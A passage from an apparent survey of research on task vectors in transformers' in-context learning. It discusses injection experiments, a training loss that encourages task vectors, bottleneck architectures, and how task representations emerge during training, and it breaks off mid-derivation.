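They hypothesize that a large language model has learned from text what an arrow means and uses the arrow's position to gather information about the task. In the small model, inputs and answers always occupy the same positions, so the arrow isn't needed to separate them and only gives the model an extra position at which to compute. They did not test this hypothesis. The explanation can't hold for all models trained from scratch, because Dong and colleagues found task vectors at the arrows of linear-attention models.

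The arrow's position may also explain the failure. The model has to predict the answer for $x_k$ at the arrow after it, so the hidden state there may contain the number $w \cdot x_k$ rather than general information about $w$. That number is useless for a different query, and it averages to zero over many random inputs, whatever the task. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the hidden states at the arrows were nearly the same for different tasks. But this explanation would not account for why the answer tokens also failed to provide a vector in prompts with arrows.

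### Depth, dimension and the number of demonstrations

Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 layers on linear regression without arrows, using problems with 4 to 9 weights. The task vector worked best with 3 to 5 layers and 4 to 7 weights, but was still noisy in most cases. In eight-layer models, predictions from the vector after 63 demonstrations were close to chance.

More demonstrations did not always help either. With five weights and four layers, or seven weights and four to six layers, the vector was best around the fourth demonstration and then got worse as the prompt grew. In general, the vector was clearest around the point where the error of ordinary in-context learning stopped falling.

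The clusters in the training data may partly explain this. Lin and Lee derived the optimal predictor for noisy regression tasks that come in clusters. Under mild assumptions, the first few demonstrations mainly change the probability of each cluster, and later ones mainly shift the estimate of the weights within a cluster. Four noiseless demonstrations can't determine five or seven weights, but they may well be enough to identify the cluster. Perhaps the vector works best while the main uncertainty is which cluster the task belongs to. Retraining the models on weights from a single Gaussian would test this, but Yang and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

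They offer two explanations for the effect of depth. One is that a deeper model can approximate the least-squares solution directly and so depends less on a task encoding computed earlier. The other is that the model still encodes the task but distributes the information over several layers. There is a summary of the task to find only if the second explanation is right.

Injecting a vector at one layer can't distinguish them. Suppose the query's position reads some information about the task in layer 2, some in layer 4 and the rest in layer 6. A vector injected after layer 5 arrives too late for the first two readings, and one injected after layer 1 may not contain the information read in layer 6. The learned mixture of hidden states, which intervenes at every layer, would be a better test for a deep model, but Yang and colleagues report their comparison of extraction methods only for three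 layers.

The effect of dimension is harder to explain, because regression with nine weights produced less clear task vectors than regression with six. If models form task vectors when they can't solve the problem directly, the harder nine-weight problem should have produced clearer ones. The model may have lacked space. Its hidden state has 64 numbers for everything, and a summary that the model can update needs 54 numbers for nine weights but only 27 for six. The width experiments used only six weights, so training a wider model on nine could show whether space matters.

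### Where the vector sits

In the three-layer regression model, the vector usually worked best after the second layer. It could not have worked any later, because the vector is injected at $z$ and the third layer's attention must carry it to the query. In models with five or six layers, Yang and colleagues found no layer that consistently held a useful vector for linear regression.

The results differed for the other tasks. In a six-layer model trained on sinusoidal regression, the best layer was usually the third. For the token mappings, with hidden states of 256 numbers, the fifth layer came out best most often. (A figure caption has the last layer instead, but a vector injected after the last layer could not reach the query.)

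Yang and colleagues infer that the task vector's location depends on how much computation remains once the model has identified the task. Linear regression requires only the product $w \cdot x$, which one layer may be able to compute, whereas the sinusoidal task also requires a sine. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in depth, and the six-layer linear model that would have allowed a comparison at equal depth had no clear task vector. The token mappings fit the explanation less well than the sinusoidal task, because they require multiplication, addition and wrapping around at 1,000, yet only one layer remains after the fifth.

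### Width and the number of training tasks

Yang and colleagues next compared hidden states of 64 and 256 numbers in models with 4, 6 and 8 layers. The wider models formed clearer task vectors for the token mappings but weaker ones for both kinds of regression.

Yang and colleagues again explain this by direct prediction. They suggest that a wide model can approximate least squares without storing the task at an intermediate step. They think the token mappings allow no such shortcut, because the model receives each number only as an arbitrary learned embedding and needs $a$ and $b$ to map one token to another, so the extra width goes into storing the task more clearly. They did not look for the shortcut inside the wide models, so this part of the explanation remains a conjecture.

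The two kinds of task also differ in number. There are only nine token mappings, which the model can learn one by one, but there are infinitely many weight vectors. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show that the number of tasks can matter a great deal. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one, and varied the number of chains in the set.

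When trained on few chains, the model built a representation of the chain from the sequence and used it in later layers to make predictions. When trained on many, it instead found earlier occurrences of the current state and predicted whatever had followed them. This is direct prediction, since it needs no stored description of the chain. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the number of training tasks alone can determine whether a task representation forms. Training a regression model on nine fixed weight vectors would show how much of the contrast in Yang and colleagues' results comes from the number of tasks.

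### Restricting what the query can read

More layers let a transformer run more steps of a calculation like the gradient descent described earlier, and wider hidden states let it store more partial results. Neither requires a summary of the task at the answer tokens, as long as the query can read the demonstrations directly. Training also provides little incentive to form one. Mittal and colleagues found that ordinary transformers predicted about as well as models of the same size that had to compress the demonstrations into a vector, and usually marginally better.

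If direct access makes the vector unnecessary, restricting that access should make the vector reappear. Yang and colleagues restricted access with sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and the few tokens just before it. A window of 3 tokens is the smallest that would let an answer token combine its own input and answer with a summary at the previous answer. They trained models with windows of 3, 5 and 7 tokens on regression with six and nine weights.

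Limiting attention to a window improved the task vectors. In the five-layer model with six weights, the vector faded after the first few demonstrations under full attention, but kept working as the prompt grew with any of the three windows. The windows made ordinary in-context learning slightly worse. Larger windows improved predictions from demonstrations but worsened those from the vector. Not every windowed model had a stable vector. Even so, this is the best evidence for the explanation by direct prediction, because the experiment varied the model's access to the demonstrations.

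Part of the stability follows from the design, however. With a window of $s$ tokens, information can travel $s - 1$ tokens per layer, so after $L$ layers a prediction depends on at most $L(s-1)/2$ demonstrations. For five layers, the limit is 5, 10 or 15 demonstrations with windows of 3, 5 or 7 tokens. Once the prompt is longer than that, the model, which has no positional embeddings, cannot distinguish the 20th demonstration from the 50th, so its vector can't fade any further with length. This doesn't explain why the vector works at all at those lengths when the full-attention model's vector does not. The window also reduces the available information. With $s = 3$, the five-layer model never has the six demonstrations needed to determine six weights. Blocking only the query's access to old demonstrations, while leaving the answer tokens free to read them, would separate the two effects.

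Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, built this kind of restriction into a linear-attention model. The demonstrations exchange information through pooled vectors, and the query can read only the result, so the model has to use a task vector. Raj and Reddy compared a model that pooled one number in each of $M$ layers with a model that pooled all $M$ numbers in a single layer. The two did equally well when the weight vectors came from a Gaussian. The deep model had a lower error when the weight vectors formed a tree, in which the sign of one weight determines which weight is non-zero next. This is because what it measured in one layer could depend on the weight it had measured in the layer before.

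To check that the deep model worked this way, Raj and Reddy ran it on one task and recorded the matrices that determine what each layer extracts from the demonstrations. They then inserted these matrices into a run on another task, from a chosen layer onwards. The error rose most when the two tasks branched near the root of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer. In this model, then, what later layers extract depends on the partial task vector, and more depth makes the vector more accurate. The contrast with Yang and colleagues' deeper models suggests that depth weakens a task vector only when the query has another way to access the demonstrations, although the two architectures also differ in other respects.

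## Does forcing the model to form a task vector improve it?

Ordinary training does little to make a model form a task vector, so Yang and colleagues added a term to the training loss, which they call the task vector prompting loss. It applies the injection test during training by measuring how well the model predicts when it has only a query and one of its own hidden states.

### The task vector prompting loss

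The researcher first picks a layer $l$. Let $P_i$ be the prompt with $i$ demonstrations and a new input, and let $h_i^l$ be the hidden state at the $i$-th answer after layer $l$. Let $M_\theta([z, x'];\, h)$ be the model's prediction for a query $x'$ when $h$ has replaced the hidden state of the opening token $z$ after that layer. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M_\theta(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M_\theta([z, x'];\, h_i^l),\, f(x')\big)\Big]$$

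where $\ell$ is the prediction error. The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is new. For a regression task with $w = (2,-1)$, one training step goes like this:

1. Run the model on $z$, (1,0), 2, (0,1), −1 and so on, and add up the errors of its predictions at the inputs.
2. Copy the hidden state at each answer after layer $l$. The one at −1 can draw on two demonstrations.
3. Start a second run on $z$ and a fresh query, say (3,1).
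4. After layer $l$, overwrite the hidden state of $z$ with a copied one. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the prediction is from 5.
5. Add the errors from both runs and adjust the model's weights to reduce the total.

The error in step 4 affects the later layers, which apply the vector. Through the copied hidden state, it also affects the earlier layers, which produced the vector in the first run.

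In principle, a large enough network could minimise both terms at once, because a sufficient summary allows predictions as good as those from the demonstrations. But the model doesn't have to use the vector when the demonstrations are present. In the first run, the query can attend to every demonstration in every layer, so the network could learn a separate method for each term. The loss restricts information only in the second run, although Yang and colleagues describe it as an implicit bottleneck.

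Zhmoginov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextually Guided Transformers via Low-Rank Adaptation*, used a similar loss in a transformer that generates part of its later layers' weights from a running summary $s$. They cut each training sequence at a random point, freeze the summary there, and penalise errors on the rest of the sequence, which the model must predict without access to the first part. If $A$ is the first part and $B$ the rest, then

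$$I(A;B \mid s) = I(A;B) - I(s;B)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Better predictions of $B$ from $s$ raise a lower bound on the last term. When the left side reaches zero, $s$ is sufficient for predicting $B$. Without this loss, freezing the summary generally did not give accurate models on few-shot tasks. Even with the loss, the summary tended to contain irrelevant information and depend on the position in the sequence, as expected when the loss penalises missing but not superfluous information.

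### Results in eight-layer models

Yang and colleagues tested their loss on eight-layer models, where predictions from the vector had been near chance after ordinary training. They placed the vector after layer 1, 3, 5 or 7 and trained on linear regression, sinusoidal regression and the token mappings. With the vector at an intermediate or late layer, its predictions nearly matched those from 63 demonstrations. Ordinary in-context learning stayed about as accurate as before.

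The first layer is a poor place for the vector because the model has no positional embeddings, so its first attention layer receives the earlier tokens as an unordered collection. Swapping the answers of two earlier demonstrations may change the task, but it leaves the hidden state at the last answer after layer 1 exactly the same, however long the model is trained.

These results use the average vector from 50 prompts, which makes the method look better. In a three-layer regression model trained with the new loss, the task vector outperformed the ordinary model's, however many prompts were averaged. But it matched ordinary in-context learning only after averaging over five prompts, even though the loss had trained the model on vectors from single prompts.

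### Altered tasks

A model that forms a clear task vector might also perform better on unfamiliar tasks. Yang and colleagues tested this by prompting the models with altered demonstrations, without injecting a task vector.

| Training task | Change at test time | Models trained with the new loss, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | squared inputs, $y = w\cdot(x \odot x)$ | slightly better with the vector after layer 5 or 7 |
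| Linear regression | yes/no answers, outliers or noise | equal or slightly better with the vector after layer 7 |
| Linear regression | rescaled weights and inputs | worse |
| Sinusoidal regression | square root in place of sine | better for some layers |
| Token mappings | a different mapping from the sixth position on | much better |

The first gain is hard to interpret. With Gaussian inputs, the squares are uncorrelated with the inputs themselves, so the best linear prediction is zero whatever $w$ is. A model can lower its error by giving answers closer to zero, without having learned anything about squares. In the square-root test, the change affects how the model must apply $w$, and a better record of $w$ can't supply a function that was absent from training. (The square root also has no real value for the half of all inputs where $w \cdot x$ is negative.)

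The results are clearer when the mapping changes partway through the demonstrations. Usually none of the nine mappings then fits every demonstration, and training did not teach the model which demonstrations to follow. Yang and colleagues suggest that the new loss helps the model filter out the earlier, unrelated demonstrations.

We don't know whether the vector causes any of these gains, because the query could attend to the demonstrations at every layer. Yang and colleagues mention blocking attention to the demonstrations after layer $l$ to save computation. Doing this on the altered tasks would also test whether the model relies on the vector, since a model that does should lose little accuracy.

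### Hidden Markov models and automata

The next experiments were closer to language modelling and used GINC, a synthetic dataset in which each document comes from one of five hidden Markov models. In these random processes, an unseen state changes from step to step and produces the visible tokens. Yang and colleagues scattered 192 dashes through each document of 576 tokens. They took the transformer's hidden state at a dash, after the fifth of its eight layers, and injected it at a dash in a separate ten-token sequence from the same process.

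At test time the model received short fragments, each with a dash before its last token, and had to complete the final one. The model trained with the new loss did better than an ordinary one on normal prompts and with the vector alone. It also did better when random tokens replaced an average of one in ten answers, and when the process changed at the second fragment. Here the vector came from a single prompt, so averaging can't explain its success. But Yang and colleagues point out that the vector may contain extra information from the fragment just before the dash, which makes its accuracy hard to compare with that of ordinary prompts.

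The second dataset, RegBench, uses finite automata, networks of states with rules for which tokens may come next. Yang and colleagues trained the model on 100 automata with up to 20 states and placed the vector after the fourth of eight layers. Each prompt contained 32 sequences from one automaton, and a prediction counted as correct if the automaton allowed it. The new loss slightly improved ordinary in-context learning and greatly improved predictions from the vector. The model was also more robust when 4 of the 32 answers were random or when 4 of the sequences came from a different automaton.

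In both experiments, the new loss also trained the model on additional short sequences. Yang and colleagues do not report a control trained on the same sequences without injection, so some of the improvement on ordinary prompts may come from the extra training.

### A network that can read only the summary

Mittal and colleagues built the bottleneck into the architecture, so that the answer to the query could depend on the demonstrations only through a compressed vector. A four-layer transformer compressed 16 to 128 demonstrations, and a second network, either another four-layer transformer or a feed-forward network with three hidden layers, answered the query. The ordinary transformer of the same size had eight layers.

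Every regression model became much less accurate when queries had a wider spread than in training, though the ordinary transformer's accuracy fell slightly less than the others'. On classification, all the models performed fairly well on such queries.

Three other problems tested the models on new combinations of familiar parts. In one, Alchemy, the task is to predict how potions transform stones under hidden rules. There are 167,424 possible sets of rules, and Mittal and colleagues kept 100,000 of them for testing. The other two problems used a symbolic version of a visual IQ test and a dataset of cells in which biologists had targeted one or two genes. Again, all the models did fairly well, and the bottleneck didn't help significantly.

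Mittal and colleagues then tested whether the failures arose because the vector described the task poorly. They trained the compressing network to make the true task variable readable from the vector, but this made almost no difference. Replacing the second network with a correct formula, which had worked for linear regression, solved most of the tasks. In their main linear-regression experiment, the inputs were one-dimensional, so the second network only had to multiply two numbers, but it had not learned to do this for larger input values.

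The exception was regression on functions from a random neural network with two inputs and 64 hidden units, where even the correct formula performed poorly. Such a network has at least 192 weights, but the model received at most 128 answers to infer them from. For most tasks, Mittal and colleagues could read the task variable from the bottleneck, and the failure came after the bottleneck, although *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) cites the study as a case where task vectors do not appear.

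### New combinations of known parts

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, got a very different result from a bottleneck. They built every task from six fixed matrices $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_6$. A task code $z$ of six numbers mixes the matrices, and the answer (apart from a rescaling of the mixture) is

$$y = a \cdot \sigma\!\left(\sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m\,\theta_m\, x\right)$$

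where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry and $a$ is a fixed vector. Each task used two of the matrices. One that used the first two might have the code (0.65, 0.85, 0, 0, 0, 0). Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 appeared in training and 3 only at test time, so every matrix was familiar but some combinations were new.

An ordinary transformer fitted the training pairs fairly well but failed on the new ones. A linear probe fitted only on training pairs could still recover $z$ from the transformer's hidden states for the new pairs, so the model had information about the task but did not use it to predict the answer.

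In Kobayashi and colleagues' second model, a transformer outputs a six-number code, and a hypernetwork turns that code into the weights of a small network that answers the query. They trained the whole model on prediction error alone, without revealing the true codes or matrices, and it did generalise to the new pairs.

This success depended on which pairs the model had trained on. In one experiment, six training pairs formed a ring (1–2, 2–3 and so on, back to 1). In another, six pairs formed two separate groups, so matrices 1, 2 and 3 never appeared alongside 4, 5 and 6. The hypernetwork model did far worse on new pairs after training on the separate groups than after training on the ring.

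The small network had 32 hidden units, twice as many as the true one, so it could fit the training data perfectly by using half of them for each group. But for a task that combines $\theta_1$ and $\theta_4$, it would then compute $\sigma(z_1\theta_1 x) + \sigma(z_4\theta_4 x)$ instead of the correct $\sigma(z_1\theta_1 x + z_4\theta_4 x)$, which is different because $\sigma$ is nonlinear. The ordinary transformer did equally badly with either set of training pairs, which suggests that it had not learned the matrices as separate parts.

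The model could have done so in principle, but it learned a different solution in training. Kobayashi and colleagues describe weights for a linear-attention transformer with one head per matrix. Head $m$ multiplies $\theta_m x$ by $z_m$, the heads' outputs add up to the required sum, and the feed-forward layer applies $\sigma$.

The hypernetwork model failed completely on tasks from a new random network that shared no matrices with the training tasks, while the ordinary transformer kept some ability.

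### What makes these results compatible

Suppose we express the model's summary $s$ in the same coordinates as the true task variable $z$. Let $g$ be the correct rule for computing answers and $r$ the rule that the network has learned. The prediction error then splits into two parts:

$$r(s,x) - g(z,x) = \big[r(s,x) - g(s,x)\big] + \big[g(s,x) - g(z,x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the error in reading the summary, and the second is the error in the summary itself. Mittal and colleagues' extra training signal targeted the second bracket, while the correct formula removed the first. In linear regression the second bracket equals $(s - z)\cdot x$, so tripling the input triples the error, which does little harm if the summary is accurate. The first bracket is not guaranteed to grow only in proportion to the input, because training constrains $r$ only for the summaries and queries that occur in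 the training data.

| Model | Can the query read the demonstrations? | What reads the vector | Results outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, new loss | yes | the transformer's later layers | mixed |
| Mittal and colleagues, learned reader | no | a general-purpose network | no better than an ordinary transformer |
| Mittal and colleagues, correct formula | no | the true rule | much better on most tasks |
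| Kobayashi and colleagues | no | a network with the same structure as the tasks | good on new pairs, very poor on unrelated tasks |

Kobayashi and colleagues built part of the true tasks' structure into their model, though not the true rule itself. The model's code enters through a weighted sum of matrices, as in the true tasks, so what the model learns about a matrix from one pair carries over to the others. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that a bottleneck is enough by itself. Testing a bottleneck followed by a general-purpose network would have separated the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the built-in structure.

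The ordinary transformers of Mittal and colleagues handled new combinations and the one Kobayashi and colleagues trained did not, probably partly because the tasks differed. In Alchemy, each potion changes only one property of a stone, and the model trained on more than 67,000 sets of rules. Kobayashi and colleagues used 12 pairs, and their two matrices interact inside a nonlinear function.

Later work also separates inferring a task from carrying it out. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025) does so in a model that learns tasks one after another, and reports some potential for handling new combinations. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), a hypernetwork builds a small network from examples of one-dimensional grid puzzles. Adding a label that identifies the task improved accuracy on the training tasks but reduced it on new combinations and on transformations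 left out of training. The content of the summary therefore matters as well as the separation, because a label that identifies a known task doesn't describe how a new one works.

Reading the task vector may not be the weaker step in every model. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning the earlier layers of pretrained language models can improve task encoding and performance more than fine-tuning the later ones. One way to tell whether the problem is in forming the vector or reading it is to keep the model's weights fixed and optimise the vector itself. If even the best vector gives poor predictions, the problem is in the layers that read it. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026; a different team from the Yang et al. cited above) trains vectors directly in this way.

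## How do separate task representations arise during training?

For a task vector to work, a transformer's earlier layers must learn to produce it and its later layers must learn to use it. Neither ability seems to help without the other. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) followed a small transformer through training to see when the two abilities appear, in a study first titled *Emergence of Abstractions* and later published as *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*.

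### The encoder-decoder account

Suppose every task belongs to one of a few kinds, and write $z$ for the kind. As with a fixed set of tasks, the best prediction from demonstrations $D$ is an average weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_z p(z \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D, z)$$

Han and colleagues propose that the network divides this calculation between its layers. In the step they call encoding, earlier layers turn the demonstrations into a hidden state that lies in a different region for each kind of task. In the step they call decoding, later layers apply the prediction method that suits that region.

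Their formula leaves $D$ out of the last factor, which is correct only if $z$ determines the task completely. In their experiment, the kind of task determines only part of it. The account therefore requires the vector to encode less than the hypothesis of Hendel and colleagues does, in which the later layers never return to the demonstrations. Here the region can determine which method the later layers use, while the details still come from the prompt.

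### Sparse regression with four hidden bases

Each task was a linear regression with $D = 16$ weights, of which only $r = 4$ were non-zero. Han and colleagues divided the 16 coordinates into four groups of four, which they call bases. For every prompt, they picked one basis at random and drew its four weights from a standard Gaussian. If the basis $B_1$ consisted of the first four coordinates, the weight vector $w$ might be $(0.3, -1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0, \dots, 0)$. The answers contained noise with variance 0.01, and the prompts did not include a label for the basis.

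The model was a 12-layer GPT-2 with 8 attention heads per layer. It trained for 80,000 steps on batches of 128 prompts, each with up to 20 demonstrations, to minimise squared error. (The main text gives a width of 128 and the appendix 256. Only the larger figure fits the 9.5 million parameters they report.)

A model that knows the basis has four unknown weights, so four noiseless demonstrations determine them. A model that doesn't know it may have to treat all 16 weights as unknown. To see what lies between, suppose the model considers $d$ coordinates, including the right four, and picks the shortest weight vector on them that fits the data. Then $n$ random inputs pin down $n$ of the $d$ directions. Since the squared length of $w$ is 4 on average, the expected error without noise is

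$$E_n = 4\left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right) \quad \text{for } n \le d$$

and zero after that.

| Coordinates considered | Error after 0 examples | After 4 | After 8 | After 16 | Average over 0 to 19 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The top row is a worst case, because a model that does not know the bases can still exploit the fact that most weights are zero. One way to do this is LASSO, a form of least squares that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so favours solutions with many zeros. Han and colleagues therefore expect such a model's error to approach zero between 4 and 16 examples.

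The bottom row is slightly optimistic, because the model also has to infer the basis. After four demonstrations, every basis can still fit the answers exactly, although the wrong ones usually need larger weights. A fifth demonstration almost surely rules out the wrong bases, so a model that recognises the basis needs about five examples.

### The order in which the bases separate

Early in training, the model's predictions were similar to those of a weighted LASSO on all 16 coordinates. Around epoch 10, its error fell abruptly on $B_1$ and by less on the other three bases. At epoch 20, the hidden states after layer 5 formed two clusters, one for $B_1$ and one for the other three bases. The error on those three fell again around epoch 40. By the end of training, there were four clusters, and the model was close to four-dimensional regression on every basis.

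$B_2$, $B_3$ and $B_4$ improved at epoch 10 even though the model could not yet tell them apart, possibly because it could already rule out $B_1$. Based on the table, ruling out $B_1$ leaves only 12 coordinates and lowers the average error from 1.7 to 1.3, though Han and colleagues do not make this calculation. For $B_1$ itself, the error falls from 1.7 to 0.5. This would produce one large drop for $B_1$ and two smaller drops for each of the others, which is what they observed.

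All four bases were equally common and equally hard, so the model presumably learned $B_1$ first because of the random initial weights. In three repetitions with other random seeds, the error curve for one basis differed from the others in two runs, and the errors for all four bases fell together in the third. With six bases in 24 coordinates, the model learned one basis after about 100 epochs and another after about 200, and did not distinguish the other four until about 300. The model therefore often learns tasks one at a time, but not always.

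Han and colleagues first showed the clusters with UMAP, which plots hidden states in two dimensions. These plots can distort distances, so the published version adds a score called task decodability. To compute it, they take 100 hidden states per task from the token just before the answer and predict each one's task by majority vote among its 10 nearest neighbors. The score is the fraction of correct predictions, so with four bases chance is 25%. During training, the score rose as the error fell.

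### Do the later layers use the separation?

To test this, Han and colleagues averaged the layer-5 hidden states over prompts from one basis and patched the average into runs on prompts from the same or a different basis, keeping the demonstrations in the prompt. Because the weights are random and centred on zero, averaging should remove most information about the individual weights but keep information about the basis. The appendix describes the patch both as an addition and as a replacement, but it was presumably an addition, since replacing the query's hidden state with an average over many queries would have erased the query.

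At epoch 20, a patch from the wrong cluster raised the error sharply, but patches among $B_2$, $B_3$ and $B_4$ did not increase it. At the end of training, a patch from any wrong basis raised the error and one from the right basis lowered it. The later layers evidently respond to information about the basis.

Han and colleagues infer that at epoch 20 the model had just two algorithms, one per cluster. The error curves are better evidence for this than the harmless patches, which are weak evidence. If the hidden states of $B_2$ and $B_3$ overlap, their averages are nearly the same vector, and exchanging them will change little whatever the later layers do.

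We also can't tell from a rise in error what the model switched to. If the vector for $B_2$ triggers regression on the coordinates of $B_2$, the prediction should depend only on those coordinates of the query. Han and colleagues report only the error. Gibson and colleagues checked what their Markov-chain model switched to. When they gave it a sequence from chain A with the task vector of chain B, its predictions followed the transition probabilities of B.

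In additional results for the paper's reviewers, Han et al. removed attention heads one at a time. In the fifth layer, one head mattered mainly for the first basis and a different head for the third. They call this direct evidence of structurally distinct algorithms. But the clusters first become clear in the fifth layer, so these heads may help recognise a basis instead of performing regression in it.

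Yang and colleagues found almost no usable vector in eight-layer regression models, whereas this 12-layer model forms clear clusters. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Yang and colleagues remove the demonstrations, so a vector that holds only the basis would fail their test completely. Even if the model knows the basis, without examples its best prediction is still zero and the expected error is still 4, as the table shows.

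### Tasks that stay together

Separation was not always complete. Han and colleagues trained a model on eight bases, four of which overlapped within the first eight coordinates and four within the other eight. Around epoch 5, the error dropped for all eight bases and the hidden states split into two groups, but the bases within each group remained mixed.

This may be partly because the remaining gain was small. By the formula above, narrowing 16 coordinates to 8 lowers the average error from 1.7 to 0.9. If each basis has four coordinates, identifying the exact basis would lower it only to 0.5. Overlapping bases are also harder to tell apart. Han and colleagues suggest that transformers sort tasks by similarity, making finer distinctions as training goes on.

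Han et al. also trained a model on an equal mixture of linear, sparse linear, quadratic and leaky ReLU regression (in which negative answers are scaled down). The model learned every task except quadratic regression. Yet task decodability after layer 6 barely changed during training, and the three learned tasks used the same attention heads. They conclude that the model uses one algorithm for all three and forms no separate task vectors. An appendix to the published paper reports clear clusters for a mixture of linear, cubic and sinusoidal regression.

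Shared representations can't fully explain how a model handles the mixture without clusters. When $w \cdot x = -2$, linear regression requires the answer −2 and the leaky variant requires a number closer to zero. A model that does both well must use the demonstrations to tell which task applies. It might store this information in a few directions that have little effect on which hidden states are neighbours, or in other layers or positions, or it might compare the query with the demonstrations directly. So a low decodability score does not prove that the model treats two tasks alike.

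### What a coincidence in time cannot prove

Han and colleagues argue that encoding and decoding depend on each other, since the clusters and the specialised predictions appear together. They add that the two may also reinforce each other, but leave this for further work. A toy calculation shows how that would look. Let $a$ be how strongly the earlier layers write the kind of task, and $b$ how strongly the later layers use it. Suppose the benefit depends on the product $ab$, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$. Gradient descent then gives

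$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1 - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1 - ab)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both near zero, each grows slowly, because writing is useless without reading and vice versa. Growth in either speeds up the other. Starting from $a = b = 0.01$, the product $ab$ takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. The error curve would show a long plateau followed by a sudden drop, with both abilities appearing at the same time.

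But the same curve could have another cause. Both abilities may depend on the model first learning to link each input to its answer, since without that link it can neither recognise the basis nor fit the weights. The patching experiment shows that a model uses the separation at a given moment, but it does not rule out this explanation of why the separation arose.

Testing how one part of a model affects another's development requires changing the first during training and observing the second. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this called clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training. They applied it to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They found that three subcircuits, each developing smoothly, interact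 to form these heads, which may explain why the loss appears to drop suddenly.

Their work also suggests that a head may be able to do the task even if removing it from the finished model does little harm. Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads reduced accuracy by at most about 1%. But when they trained the network with only one of those heads active, it learned the task whichever head they kept, though more slowly.

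In the toy model, holding $a$ at 1 changes the second equation to $db/dt = 1 - b$. The plateau disappears, and reading improves fastest at the start. The closest experiment to this is by Gibson and colleagues, who also measured task vectors directly. In a model trained on 64 Markov chains, the vectors for different chains began as diffuse clouds and became separate clusters. Meanwhile, the mutual information between the vector and the chain's identity grew towards its maximum of $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.

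They then trained models with the chain's true identity fed directly into the feed-forward network that normally reads the task vector. These models memorised the chains faster. In ordinary training, models favour the general method of counting transitions over memorising once there are more than about 94 chains. Supplying the identity raised this threshold tenfold, while only slowing the development of transition counting raised it about twofold. The time a model needs to work out which task it faces therefore seems to hold back its learning of how to use that information. The experiment doesn't test whether a network that could already use the task vector would speed up learning to produce it.

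The number of chains the model can store seems to be limited by the part that reads the task vector. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model with one network that writes the vector and another that reads it. Adding a hidden layer to the writer hardly changed the number of chains at which memorising stopped helping, but removing one from the reader cut that number to a tenth.

### Partial recognition and hidden changes

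A model's error can fall before the model has fully learned to identify the task. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention model on three tasks, each of which gave random labels to the same 64 classes of items. Each prompt contained four labelled items and a query. Accuracy plateaued at 30 to 40%, then at about 75%, before reaching 100%.

The attention patterns explain the pauses. At first, the model attended only to the query and guessed among its memorised labels. It then also attended to the labels in the prompt, but did not link them to their items. In the last phase, it matched each item with its label and used the pairs.

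Labels alone can help by elimination. Take two tasks that never agree, with $K$ classes and as many labels. The model remembers two possible labels for the query. If one of them appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other must be right. The formula that Minegishi and colleagues derive for this simplifies to an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K - 1}$$

which is 79% for eight classes. Models that they restricted to this strategy matched the prediction closely. Such a model recognises the task in some prompts and guesses in the others.

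Frequency also affected the order of learning. When one of the three tasks was much more common, the model tended to memorise that one first, and the others skipped the first phase. Frequency can't explain why $B_1$ came first in the regression experiment, where all bases were equally common.

With two attention heads per layer, the accuracy curve became smooth, but one head's attention patterns still changed abruptly. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that large language models may go through similar hidden changes while their loss falls steadily. This might also be relevant to the pretrained model in which Han and colleagues saw task decodability and accuracy rise together gradually. Attention patterns show where a head reads, but Minegishi and colleagues did not inject any hidden states, so their three phases don't establish when a usable task vector appears.

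## How can attention write the examples into one vector?

Han and colleagues' clusters show that hidden states come to differ between tasks, but not what attention writes into those states. Dong and colleagues derive this explicitly for linear transformers. In their account, the task vector is an artificial demonstration that attention forms as a weighted sum of the real ones.

Their first preprint called this the Linear Combination Conjecture. The final version, published at ICLR in 2026, renames it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations". It still claims that the vector encodes one demonstration distilled from the originals, but no longer that the model forms it by addition. The vector is still a sum in the linear model, but it need not be one in a pretrained network with softmax and feed-forward layers, so the revised conjecture is safer there but also harder to refute.

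### Attention by content and by position

Each prompt has a newly drawn $d \times d$ matrix $W$, and the answer to an input $x$ is $y = Wx$, a list of $d$ numbers. Each token's vector has two halves. An input token has $x in the first half and zeros in the second, while an answer token has zeros in the first half and $y$ in the second. An arrow token is all zeros. The prompt ends with another all-zero token, where the model has to write its answer. Each token also has a one-hot position, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the prompt.

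Dong and colleagues restrict the weight matrices so that the two halves never mix. Write $X_\ell$ for the input halves of all tokens after layer $\ell$, one token per column, and $Y_\ell$ for the answer halves. Leaving out the factor $1/n$, a layer computes

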